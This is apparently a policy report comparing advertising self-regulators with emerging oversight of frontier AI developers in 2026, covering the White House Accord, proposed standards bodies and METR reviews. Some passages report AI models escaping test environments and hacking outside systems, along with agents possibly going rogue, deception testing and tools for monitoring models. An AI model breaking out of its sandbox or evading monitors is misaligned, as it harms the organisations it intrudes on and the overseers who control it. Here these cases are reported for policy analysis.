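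Ofcom is legally responsible for regulating broadcast adverts but seems to leave the levy to the industry. When someone requested five letters about the levy between Ofcom and the heads of the ASA, Asbof and Basbof from the previous five years, Ofcom replied that it held none (*Communications with ASA, Asbof and Basbof*). Ofcom may still examine funding when it renews the co-regulation arrangements, since it referred the requester to its documents on the latest renewal.

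### Fees in the United States, contributions in Brazil

NAD's funders are easier to identify, because companies pay to file challenges. Frankfurt Kurnit's *NAD Updates Filing Fees for 2025* reports that NAD raised the fee for a standard case that year for all but the smallest companies. BBB National Programs' *Filing Tracks at a Glance* says the fees cover only some of the administrative costs.

By a rough calculation, NAD's fees from challengers brought in at most about $4.3 million in 2025, and probably much less. NAD closed 83 new competitor challenges that year, and the estimate assumes that competitors filed all 26 fast-track and all six complex cases and that every challenger paid the top rate. The rest of NAD's funding has to come from elsewhere in BBB National Programs, which also has corporate supporters, called National Partners.

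Fees give NAD a reason to please the companies that file cases, and advertisers rarely win. But in 2025 advertisers did slightly worse in the cases NAD opened through its own monitoring, where no challenger pays a fee. If NAD were favouring paying challengers, advertisers should do worse in the cases those challengers file. The companies that regularly file cases are also regular defendants, so NAD would soon annoy them if it always sided with challengers.

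CONAR relies on contributions from the trade associations behind it and from their member advertisers, agencies and media. The associations also supply most of its judges.

### Who sits in judgment

| | ASA Council | NARB panel | CONAR Ethics Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | One council for all cases | Five members for each appeal | 204 volunteers in eight chambers |
| Members from outside the industry | About two-thirds | Normally one in five | 27, or 13% |
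| What the public can read free | Full rulings for five years | Summaries | Decisions on its website |

The ASA is the only one of the three with a lay majority. The other members of its Council have worked in advertising or the media. Its chair, Nicky Morgan, is a former government minister. At NAD, staff lawyers rather than industry volunteers make the first decision. The industry therefore has a majority only on appeal, where three of the five panel members normally come from advertisers and one from an agency.

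The figures for CONAR come from Shimabucoro (2025), in *Publicidade Médica*, a presentation of CONAR's view of medical advertising. Advertisers hold 32 seats, agencies hold 30, and newspapers, magazines, broadcasters, billboard owners and internet media together hold 68. If CONAR spread its 27 civil society members evenly, each chamber of about 25 would have three or four of them, so they would have to persuade other members to win a vote.

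The industry also chooses those outsiders. Barbosa, Leite and Britto (2022), in *Restricting Unhealthy Food and Beverage Advertising in Brazil*, point out that they are selected by CONAR's Superior Council, which is made up of representatives of the founding trade bodies. A consumer advocate who has spent years attacking the industry seems unlikely to get a seat. Barbosa and colleagues also have a position in the argument, since they report grants from public health funders who support restrictions on food advertising.

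Conflict-of-interest rules disqualify a NARB panel member whose employer sells a product that competes directly with the advertiser's, and require ASA Council members to stand aside from cases that touch their own interests. These rules stop a judge from helping a particular company, but they cannot correct for a view that everyone in the trade shares, such as a belief that a bit of exaggeration is harmless.

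The ASA's Independent Reviewer takes a second look at the Council's decisions, but the Council can reject the Reviewer's advice. Sir Hayden Phillips held the post for 15 years. Rachel Childs filled it temporarily after he retired, and Sarah Munby now holds it. Long service helps a reviewer understand the Council's habits, but it may also lead the reviewer to accept them as normal.

Publishing rulings probably prevents capture better than any rule about panels, because outsiders need to read the decisions to test for bias. The ASA gave academics its complaints data and puts every ruling online. In Brazil, CONAR told a researcher who first approached it in 2017 that copies of case files were expensive. The researcher had to visit its offices twice before it agreed in 2018 to release the decisions. CONAR then put summaries and full texts on its website.

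### Rules that suit the trade

The advertising industry writes the British and Brazilian codes, so critics expect the codes to leave profitable practices alone. Research on food advertising supports this, because companies kept their promises while children still saw a lot of junk food ads.

In Brazil, campaigners say that all advertising to children is abusive and therefore illegal, while the advertisers' association says that it should depend on the case. In March 2016 the Superior Tribunal of Justice, Brazil's highest court on federal law, ruled against a promotion that offered children a Shrek watch for buying five packs of biscuits and paying five reais. A year later it ruled against Sadia, a frozen food company, over collectible soft toys. Sadia argued that adults buy frozen food, but the judges concluded from the prize that the campaign was aimed at children. In both cases a public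 court went further than the industry's position.

ICAS replies that companies comply more readily with rules they helped to write, and that legislators may not foresee how a law will affect the market. This has some merit, since a strict code that most advertisers ignored would protect fewer people than a modest one they followed. But the argument would justify almost any rule, however weak, as long as advertisers obeyed it.

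A weak code does not stop a court or a legislature from going further. The Brazilian judges were free to apply the consumer code whatever CONAR thought. But as Barbosa and colleagues explain, a campaign can make its money before the case ends, and a judgment against one advert does not oblige other judges to rule the same way on the next. When the private rules are narrow, campaigners therefore have to challenge adverts in court one at a time.

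### Complaints as a weapon against rivals

Companies can also influence a regulator by choosing what it works on. An academic analysis of the British system tested this using all 146,062 complaints that the ASA received from 2010 to 2014 and the 4,832 rulings it published in that period. The analysis compared the subjects and outcomes of competitors' complaints with those of everyone else's, then counted how often each company appeared in the rulings as complainant or target.

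Competitors made 1,591 complaints, about 1% of the total, while the public made 96%. But competitors complained almost ten times as often in 2014 as in 2010. The ASA resolved 64% of competitors' complaints, by persuading the advertiser or finding a breach, compared with 22% of the public's. Competitors complained mostly about misleading claims, which are easier to prove than offence.

Competitors' complaints also took up a disproportionately large share of the ASA's formal work. At least one competitor was a complainant in 629 of the published rulings, or 13%.

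The analysis sorted companies into four types by how often they complained and how often others complained about them:

- Indifferent firms, the great majority, rarely had anything to do with the ASA.
- "Angelic" firms complained often but attracted few complaints.
- "Deviant" firms attracted many complaints but made few.
- "Predatory" firms did both.

BT, Virgin Media, Sky, Tesco and Asda ranked high on both lists. The analysis described this as a new form of capture, in which firms also use the system meant to govern their industry to compete with one another. It suggested that predatory firms break the rules themselves while insisting that others keep them.

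The counts are solid, but "predatory" is an overstatement. BT and Tesco advertise constantly, so they would appear on both lists even if they were as honest as a small company that runs one campaign a year. The analysis did not adjust for the number of adverts each company ran. There is also no sign in the figures that the most frequent complainants were filing baseless complaints. The 14 companies that appeared as complainants in five or more rulings won at least part of their case 82% of the time on average, against 74% for companies that appeared once, a difference that was not statistically significant.

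The tenfold rise may also have an innocent explanation. In 2011 the ASA began to regulate what companies said on their own websites and social media, and 57% of competitors' complaints were about the internet. Companies may have started making complaints that the ASA would previously have turned away.

Companies with lawyers can still steer a regulator toward their own disputes, leaving less attention for the public. One remedy in the analysis is to charge companies for complaining about rivals, with higher fees for those with a bad record. Fees may not deter large companies, since NAD in the US charges them tens of thousands of dollars and the mobile networks still challenge one another constantly. A public regulator might not help either, since telecoms companies already had one and were still among the heaviest users of the British system. The more promising remedy is for the regulator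 to look for problems itself, and the ASA has since moved much of its effort from complaints to monitoring.

### Judges who think like advertisers

Critics say CONAR's judges share the outlook of the people who make adverts. In 2011 CONAR dismissed a complaint by Alana, a children's rights group, about a McDonald's advert shown with the trailer for the animated film *Rio*. The rapporteur portrayed Alana as a witch who hated children and would keep them on bread and water. Alana said it no longer recognised CONAR as a serious guardian of advertising ethics.

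*Mulheres, propaganda e autorregulação publicitária no Brasil* (Alves, 2019), a master's dissertation, examines 146 cases from 2006 to 2016 in which people complained about how adverts treated women. CONAR, Brazil's advertising self-regulator, dismissed 64% of them, suspended the advert in 27%, and ordered a change or gave a warning in the rest. About 60% of the decisions treated the complaint as a difference of opinion, and almost a third relied on humour.

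In one case, an agency advertised for a "charming, fragrant and talented" female art director, adding that a talented man would do too. Five people complained. The agency answered that it was addressing other advertising people informally. The rapporteur recommended dismissing the case and wrote that restricting such adverts would be an invitation to boredom.

Men acted alone as rapporteur in 59% of the cases and women in 36%. Women accepted the complaint, wholly or partly, about half the time, and men about a third of the time. The difference matters because CONAR dismissed every complaint that the rapporteur rejected. But the comparison covers about 53 cases for women and 86 for men, and the two groups may have received different kinds of case.

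The third chamber dismissed 73% of its cases and the sixth only 30%. The sex of the rapporteur cannot explain the gap, because women were rapporteurs in about half the cases in both chambers. Each chamber heard only roughly two or three dozen cases, but an advertiser's chances seem to have depended on which group of volunteers heard the case.

CONAR's defenders can point out that it is not lenient in general, since it dismissed only about a fifth of complaints in Machado Meyer's count of 2024 decisions across all kinds of advert. Taste is also hard to judge, and a high dismissal rate might mean that many complaints were weak. Alves starts from feminist theory and reads most of the adverts as harmful, but a panel of ordinary viewers might have been divided. Without independent ratings of the same adverts, nobody can say how many of the dismissals were wrong.

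CONAR also changed its mind in at least one case. In 2012 it dismissed a complaint about adverts for Azulim cleaning products that cast a Black woman as a maid. The adverts ran again, three women complained, and in 2016 CONAR gave the company a warning. The rapporteur wrote that society increasingly valued diversity.

Rodrigues, Hemais and Costa (2022), in *The 40 years of discourse on racism in the Brazilian advertising self-regulation*, put more of the blame on the code. They analysed the language of the racism cases that CONAR judged from 1980 to 2020 and concluded that codes descended from the International Chamber of Commerce's 1937 code are ill-equipped to deal with racism. They expect the same weakness in other countries with such codes. Because their study is a critical reading of texts, it cannot show how often a different code would have changed the ruling. If they are right, adding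 lay members would not be enough, because the new members would apply the same inadequate rules.

The lay majority on Britain's ASA Council is the obvious answer to the charge of capture, and the case for it is reasonable. But its effect on rulings remains an assumption, because no similar study has compared the Council's decisions with those of a panel drawn from the trade.

### Keeping legislation away

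The bodies do little to deny that they exist partly to prevent laws. BBB National Programs says the industry formed NAD in response to calls for government regulation. ICAS warns advertisers that if policymakers think adverts mislead or offend people, they will feel obliged to write detailed restrictions or bans. A panel that the law firm Lewis Silkin hosted with the ASA's chief executive began with a similar account of self-regulation's origins. In its write-up, the firm concluded that self-regulation had since become more than a way to avoid legislation.

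Advertisers in Brazil still use self-regulation as a defence against legislation. They told a hearing in the lower house of Congress that the country already had some of the strictest ethical rules on advertising to children, citing a study by their own association and CONAR, the advertising self-regulator. In 2025 CONAR presented the Senate with its record on betting adverts, including 72 cases since the start of 2024. Bills to restrict the advertising of unhealthy food have repeatedly failed in Congress against opposition from the food and advertising industries.

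None of this proves that CONAR prevented a law from passing. The food industry is powerful and would have lobbied anyway. Legislators may sensibly leave a subject alone if a private body is handling it well.

British food advertising offers a better test, because self-regulation did not prevent legislation there. The CAP code already restricted adverts for food high in fat, salt or sugar, but Parliament went further with the Health and Care Act 2022. The Act's advertising restrictions came into force in January 2026, after several delays.

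The restrictions cover television, on-demand services and paid online adverts, but only for products that are high in fat, salt or sugar and belong to a category listed in the law. An advert counts only if people in Britain could reasonably be expected to identify it as being for such a product. Companies with fewer than 250 employees are exempt, and so are brand adverts. A large chocolate maker therefore cannot pay for an Instagram post that shows a chocolate bar, but it can pay for one about the company. A confectioner with 40 employees can still promote its fudge.

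The ASA now applies these rules alongside Ofcom, which pays it for the work. Those payments probably make up most or all of the £290,000 in consultancy income that the ASA reported for 2025. That was about 2% of the ASA's budget, so it still gets most of its money from the levy on the advertisers it regulates.

Parliament legislated on food advertising despite the ASA, so the argument that a private body makes legislation impossible is wrong. The trade's code may still have helped to delay the law, and ministers who think well of the ASA may need more persuading that a law is necessary. Woodford reports that the culture department regards self-regulation as a success. Morgan, the ASA's chair, writes that when people call for advertising to be banned or regulated, the ASA considers "whether and how such regulation might work in practice". This is useful advice from an expert body, but the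 ASA also has an interest in keeping its place in the system.

Giving the ASA the job saves Ofcom from building the same capacity, because the ASA already knows the advertisers and scans millions of adverts. But most of the ASA's funding comes from companies that lose sales if it reads the law strictly. The main protection is that Parliament wrote the rule, so CAP could not settle the doubt over brand adverts in the industry's favour by itself.

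The industry now tries to influence the law itself. The government has consulted on changing the Nutrient Profiling Model, the scoring system that decides which foods count as less healthy. In July 2026 Woodford, the head of the advertisers' lobby, raised the difficulties this would cause advertisers at a meeting of the Online Advertising Taskforce (2026). The government minister who chairs the taskforce was there, as were its deputy chair, Mark Lund, who raises the ASA's money as chair of Asbof, and Parker, who runs the ASA. The minutes do not record Lund or Parker commenting on the model.

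## How frontier AI developers are overseen in December 2026

Frontier AI developers in the United States are overseen through a handful of state laws, voluntary federal testing, and the developers' own public promises. Nobody judges their models the way the ASA judges adverts. A body that did so would have to work alongside these arrangements or replace some of them.

### State laws and federal testing

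California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Each company writes its own plan, so the state can punish a developer for breaking the plan but has little say in how strict it is. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act. In November 2026 it also launched a research centre at SUNY Binghamton, a state university, to test frontier systems independently (Daws, 2026, *New York launches frontier AI centre at SUNY Binghamton*).

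The U.S. Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests some models but depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026), Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy write that companies give outside testers access to one release at a time, at their own discretion and under non-disclosure agreements. Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was chief AI adviser at the federal standards institute. The National Advertising Division (NAD) also depends on what companies choose to show it, but it can rule against an advertiser that shows too little, while CAISI has no power to block a release.

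### The Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new name for AI. Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia sent their chief executives, and OpenAI sent its president, Greg Brockman. Elon Musk signed for xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the six. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises them:

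1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
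4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

The external auditor does the work most like an advertising body's, but each company hires its own auditor, who reports to a committee of the company's board. By contrast, Apple did not choose NAD to examine its adverts, and the outcome was public.

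The Accord created no new regulatory requirements and no organisation to apply it, whereas advertising self-regulation has a private body that decides whether a firm has broken the rules. Trump told reporters that the Accord was "morally binding" and that AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as making industry self-regulation Washington's response to a run of safety failures. The companies did agree to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which could produce a common code, and they accepted that laws or regulations might eventually follow. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the Accord only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility.

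The clause about hacking responds to recent incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, another internal team would not have helped much, because staff had already seen the danger and managers did not act on it. A board committee would have helped only if somebody had told it about the warnings.

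### The dates set on 3 December

The Accord had no deadlines until the administration's AI task force met the six companies on 3 December. The task force had adopted its charter in October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. Its chairman is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who once ran the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises the securities trade. That evening the White House published what the companies had agreed, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports:

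| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a roadmap, with dates, for bringing in technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Finish a minimum set of internal standards that the controls must meet |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping to the Accord |

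The wording on the board committee is the weakest. The companies "will aim to have" it meet, according to the White House statement in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), a Reuters report published by The Jerusalem Post.

The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so at first they may have only a roadmap to check the controls against. They have no deadline for finishing. The standards are also internal, so six auditors could apply six different standards, whereas in advertising the same code applies to small and large firms.

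The Accord also carries no penalty for missing a deadline (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). A company that ignored the deadlines would risk its reputation and the President's goodwill. That goodwill may matter a lot to firms that sell to the government, but it depends on his mood and lasts only while he holds office.

### Hassabis's proposal and the Treasury's

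Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a more ambitious plan on 14 July 2026. He called for a US-led standards body to which developers would submit their most powerful models up to 30 days before release. The body would test each model for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities and for a capacity to deceive. Developers would take part voluntarily at first, but once the process had proved itself, they would have to take part to release a model in the United States. According to *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), the body could also slow the industry down if necessary.

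Hassabis expected industry to provide most of the body's funding. He argued that it would need a lot of money to hire world-class specialists and pay for the computing used in large-scale tests (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The ASA, by comparison, runs on less than £13 million a year.

Three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. It was also modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). A close copy of FINRA would put the AI body under the SEC, an arrangement the Council on Foreign Relations writers thought could be reasonable.

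### What FINRA is

FINRA is a private, non-profit organisation that regulates American securities brokers, the firms that buy and sell shares and bonds for customers. It took its present form in 2007, but it grew out of a 1938 law that allowed associations of brokers to regulate their own members under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Nearly every firm that deals in securities with the public has to belong. FINRA sets the exams that individual brokers must pass, inspects firms, and can fine, suspend or expel them. The SEC has to approve most of its rules and hears appeals against its penalties. FINRA is therefore a supervised self-regulatory organisation, meaning a private body with compulsory membership and binding rules that a public agency oversees.

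Industry funds both FINRA and the ASA. To limit the industry's influence, FINRA requires public governors to outnumber industry ones on its board. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy report a continuing worry about "composition drift", in which the public members pick up conflicts of interest and the board gradually stops putting the public first. The ASA's lay majority could have the same problem.

In 2025, T-Mobile declined to take part in a National Advertising Division (NAD) case and kept doing business. A broker cannot do the same with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), because leaving it means losing the right to deal with the public. Congress gave FINRA this power, and the three AI companies that want to copy FINRA cannot give themselves the same power.

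### What became of the plans

The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private AI regulator, probably an outgrowth of the Treasury's work, but the draft stalled. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that it did not win enough support inside the administration. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), published by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, attributes the delay to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved. Zuckerberg and Huang both signed the Accord soon afterwards, though it required far less of them.

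OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body like the one Hassabis had described. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. The body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, does not seem to have launched by early December.

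According to 李, the planned authority would have four jobs:

- It would support testing by third parties before a model's release.
- It would set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents.
- It would spell out how the laboratories should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made.
- It would accredit auditors.

Under the Accord, each company hires an auditor without any agreed standard for who is qualified, a gap that accrediting auditors would fill. The working group had not decided whether the authority should also test models itself, or how it would enforce anything. Some members thought CAISI lacked the resources for the testing and wanted to add more tests to those it already runs.

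Membership was also unsettled. The planners did not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download. These companies could come under the standards once their models were capable enough, and the authority itself would set that threshold. Meta is one of the six signatories of the Accord, so the two arrangements would not cover the same companies.

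The group had considered well-known people for the top jobs, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. One possible scientific adviser was Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. He knows the subject well, but an ASA Council member with a comparable link to an advertiser would have to stand aside from that advertiser's cases. The list was tentative, and the group had not yet approached some of the people on it.

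### The Frontier Model Forum

Frontier AI developers already have a trade body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded in July 2023 and Amazon and Meta later joined. Its members develop good practice together, fund safety research and share information about threats, but the Forum does not judge their conduct.

The Forum resembles the Advertising Association, which brought the British advertising trade together before the ASA existed, and the proposed authority would be the counterpart of the ASA. A person who had worked with the Forum doubted that this would achieve much, telling The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry about a risk by founding another organisation. The Advertising Association's example is more encouraging, but in that case an official inquiry was waiting to see whether the new body worked.

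### Finance and advertising compared

| | Who takes part | Power to fine or expel | Public supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Nearly every firm dealing in securities with the public, by law | Both | SEC |
| NAD | Advertisers that agree to | Neither | None, but NAD can refer firms to the FTC |
| Hassabis's standards body | Volunteers at first, later every developer releasing a frontier model in the US | Developers that refused to take part could eventually lose access to the US market | Federal, on FINRA's pattern |
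| Standards Authority for Frontier AI, as planned | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, others undecided | Undecided | None |
| The Accord | Six signatories | Neither | None, though a White House task force meets the companies |

In the main proposals, Hassabis, the Treasury and the three laboratories all started from FINRA, the finance industry's self-regulator, and none of them seems to have considered advertising. But two of FINRA's features, compulsory membership and a public supervisor, had been dropped from the plans by the end of the summer. The remaining design looks more like NAD, except that NAD is backed by the FTC, to which it usually refers companies that refuse to cooperate.

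Hassabis wanted a body that would start out voluntary, like NAD, and become compulsory, like FINRA. The history of advertising self-regulation gives little reason to expect that to happen by itself. NAD has been voluntary for 55 years. In Britain, the ASA gained authority over broadcast adverts only because Ofcom already had the legal power and chose to hand the work over. The US government would have to make AI testing compulsory, and the administration has so far preferred not to.

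### Licensed private regulators

Other proposals would have governments license competing private regulators. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield set out the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). The government would set targets, such as a maximum rate for a type of accident, and each developer would have to buy oversight from a licensed firm, which would work out how to meet the targets. A firm that let its clients miss them would lose its licence. A 2025 California bill, SB 813, proposed a version in which the attorney general would approve private bodies to certify AI models, and certified developers would gain some protection from lawsuits.

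This is co-regulation with several ASAs instead of one. Competition should push the private regulators to find cheaper and better tests, since developers would want to pay less. It could also push them to be lenient, because developers can switch regulators. Credit-rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when debt issuers paid for the ratings. The scheme therefore depends on the government noticing failures and withdrawing licences, and the government might get no warning before the first rare catastrophe. The same objection applies to the Accord's auditors, who don't hold licences that could be withdrawn.

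### Who would copy advertising

BBB National Programs, which runs NAD, is the natural advocate for applying this model to AI. It has long promoted self-regulation in other fields, and in 2023 its Center for Industry Self-Regulation published principles for AI tools used in hiring and protocols for independently certifying them. It also has a financial interest, since it would be well placed to run such schemes and charge for them. Hiring software is easier to oversee than frontier models because an employer, a rejected applicant or an existing anti-discrimination agency can notice when it goes wrong, and the harm from one bad product is limited.

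The best argument for the advertising model is that companies can start it without Congress, which moved slowly on AI before the November midterm elections. The three laboratories could publish a code, appoint a panel with a lay majority and begin hearing cases in 2027. The model would also suit an administration that likes companies to police themselves. A voluntary body could show, as Hassabis hoped, whether pre-release testing works before anyone makes it compulsory.

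### Who thinks voluntary bodies are not enough

In September 2026 Bill Gates said that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and the former Meta executive Nick Clegg also criticised the idea of leaving it to the laboratories. Their worry is that the companies will go easy on themselves. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has nearly the opposite worry. In a blog post on 13 September he accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails and objects to who gets to write them. He competes with these companies, so he would be expected to say so, but the planned authority would let three firms set the threshold that decides which of their rivals it assesses. British telecoms companies managed to use the ASA against each other without having written its rules alone. (Such an agreement among competitors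 also raises antitrust questions, and a private body with public powers raises constitutional ones.)

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy support a FINRA-style body but think current proposals leave its hardest problems unsolved. Some of these problems would be even harder for an advertising-style body. NAD can publish a summary of every case, but test results showing that a model can help make a biological weapon may have to stay secret, and a body holding such results from every laboratory would be a prime target for spies. An advert also stays the same while NAD examines it, whereas developers keep changing their models after a test, and researchers have not agreed how to measure dangerous capabilities. NAD could judge Microsoft's productivity claim by reading the study behind it, but no comparable document exists for a claim that a model is safe.

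Their main remedy is to separate the writing of standards from the testing, and to fund the standards with no industry money. The companies could instead pay for shared testing equipment. This would rule out the British arrangement, in which the advertising industry both writes and funds the code. NAD would do better, since it relies largely on the FTC's standards. But no agency has yet written an equivalent of the FTC's law for a private body to apply to AI.

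Other governments have gone further. On 22 September 2026, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI, and a day later OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the UN Security Council for national and international standards. The EU already has binding rules. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them, and developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice that independent experts drafted with advice from industry and others, an arrangement close to co-regulation. Meta refused to sign the code but must still comply with the Act. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models with the developers' cooperation,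 much as CAISI does.

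## Which complaint and evidence procedures could carry over to AI

Advertising's complaint and evidence procedures would carry over to AI fairly well for checking whether a developer's public statements are true, but they would be much less useful for finding out whether the developer is doing something dangerous.

### Evidence before the claim

If a self-regulatory body for AI copied the substantiation rule, a developer that announced that its new model could not help a novice build a biological weapon would need to have test results to support the claim when it made the announcement. The developer would have to hand over the results when the body asked, and the body would not have to prove that the model was dangerous.

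METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, has already published something close to a substantiation ruling. Anthropic argued in a February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but judged the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about how its staff used the model, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer choices. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no.

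METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests. The ASA and NAD would have been stricter, since they require advertisers to hold their proof before an advert runs. But METR expected Anthropic to correct the public version, and had seen the company revise a separate report on sabotage risk between two rounds of review (METR 2026). A reviewer with no power to fine seems to have got a developer to change its text, roughly as NAD does with advertisers.

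Some advertising precedents would carry over too. NAD told Microsoft that a study of how productive people felt could not support a claim about how productive they were. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. A company could easily advertise the wrong figure, since the two measure different things.

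The rule needs claims precise enough to test, and developers rarely make them. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) calls companies' statements about the risk of losing control of AI "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove. Cotra works at METR, which does this kind of investigation, but Anthropic's own documents support the complaint. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) is built around numbered claims, one of which is that "expected harm from known misalignment is low", where misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. A self-regulatory body could ask for the evidence, but it would first have to decide what counts as low.

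Until AI developers share a standard, each can choose a test that its model passes. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international technical standards for discussion before the G20 meeting in Miami, according to UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), a ministerial answer of 3 December.

A strict rule could also lead developers to say less, as British travel agents may have done with green claims. Anthropic's August risk report runs to 186 pages, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praised the company for volunteering information, some of it alarming. If any sentence could bring a challenge, Anthropic's lawyers would probably advise a shorter report. The code would therefore have to list the statements every developer must make. Cotra notes that no company's public claims currently cover all the important questions about losing control.

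### Challenges from rivals and outsiders

Competitors would be the best-informed complainants, as they are in advertising. Google's engineers know which safety tests are easy to pass and could spot a weak one in OpenAI's documents faster than a lay panel could. A formal complaint procedure might also be legally safer than direct contact between companies. Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that developers who share safety information with each other risk breaking antitrust law, so a third party has to pass it between them.

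But rivals are the people developers least want to see their evidence. At NAD, the challenger normally sees everything the advertiser files. An AI developer's filing might describe training methods far more valuable to a rival than winning the case, and companies might file challenges just to see it. Rivals may also avoid filing challenges because they use similar tests, so challenging a competitor's method would call their own into question.

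Independent evaluators and academics don't have these conflicts, but they see much less. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with a staff member and ten business days' access to the model with its reasoning visible. Evaluators can test only what is on sale unless they have such an agreement, which they might lose by filing a challenge.

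AI companies' employees know about models that nobody else has seen. The ASA keeps members of the public anonymous when they complain, which would suit these employees better than NAD's rule that the advertiser learns who is complaining. But even an anonymous complaint about an unusual experiment might point to the few people who knew about it.

### The body's own monitoring

Monitoring what AI developers say would be easy. The ASA needed software to check 60 million adverts, but so few companies build frontier models that a small staff could read every safety document they publish.

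METR has tried the harder job of monitoring what the companies do. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might go rogue. METR did not need a complaint to start, and the exercise resembled the ASA's surveys of a whole market. It included Meta, which the planners of the Standards Authority for Frontier AI expected to leave out of their first assessments. Apart from exceptions marked in the report, METR found that none of the redactions mattered to its conclusions.

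But all four companies had agreed to take part, whereas the ASA can collect an advert without asking the advertiser. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found a similar limit in the available technology. It rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting models while people are using them. Fifteen already rest on commercial technology, but they are ready only where the company running the model cooperates and its users have low or moderate skill. A second person checked only seven of the ratings and disagreed slightly on two, so the ratings are best read as informed judgments.

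Privacy is a further obstacle. Adverts are public, but monitoring a model in use requires examining what people ask it.

### Decisions that build precedent

If a self-regulatory body published its reasons for every decision, developers would learn what evidence it accepts. Five rulings on airline adverts apparently changed what the whole industry said about the climate. Cotra expects similar benefits from publishing the evidence about AI risk. Developers learn about each other's safety work mainly from public documents, because they find it hard to share details privately. Publication would also let outside scientists contribute, and it would let readers judge the evaluators, making it harder for a company to rely on a friendly one.

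An AI body would decide far fewer cases than NAD, so its precedents would build up slowly. A ruling on one version of a model may also be obsolete before anyone cites it because, as Ball observes, developers update their models almost weekly. Rulings about kinds of evidence would last longer. For example, a ruling that a survey of feelings cannot prove a gain in output would apply to any model.

Some details would have to stay secret, but a decision can still be useful without them. METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and published its method without its prompts or code. Cotra believes a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as METR's staff could.

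### An invented case from start to finish

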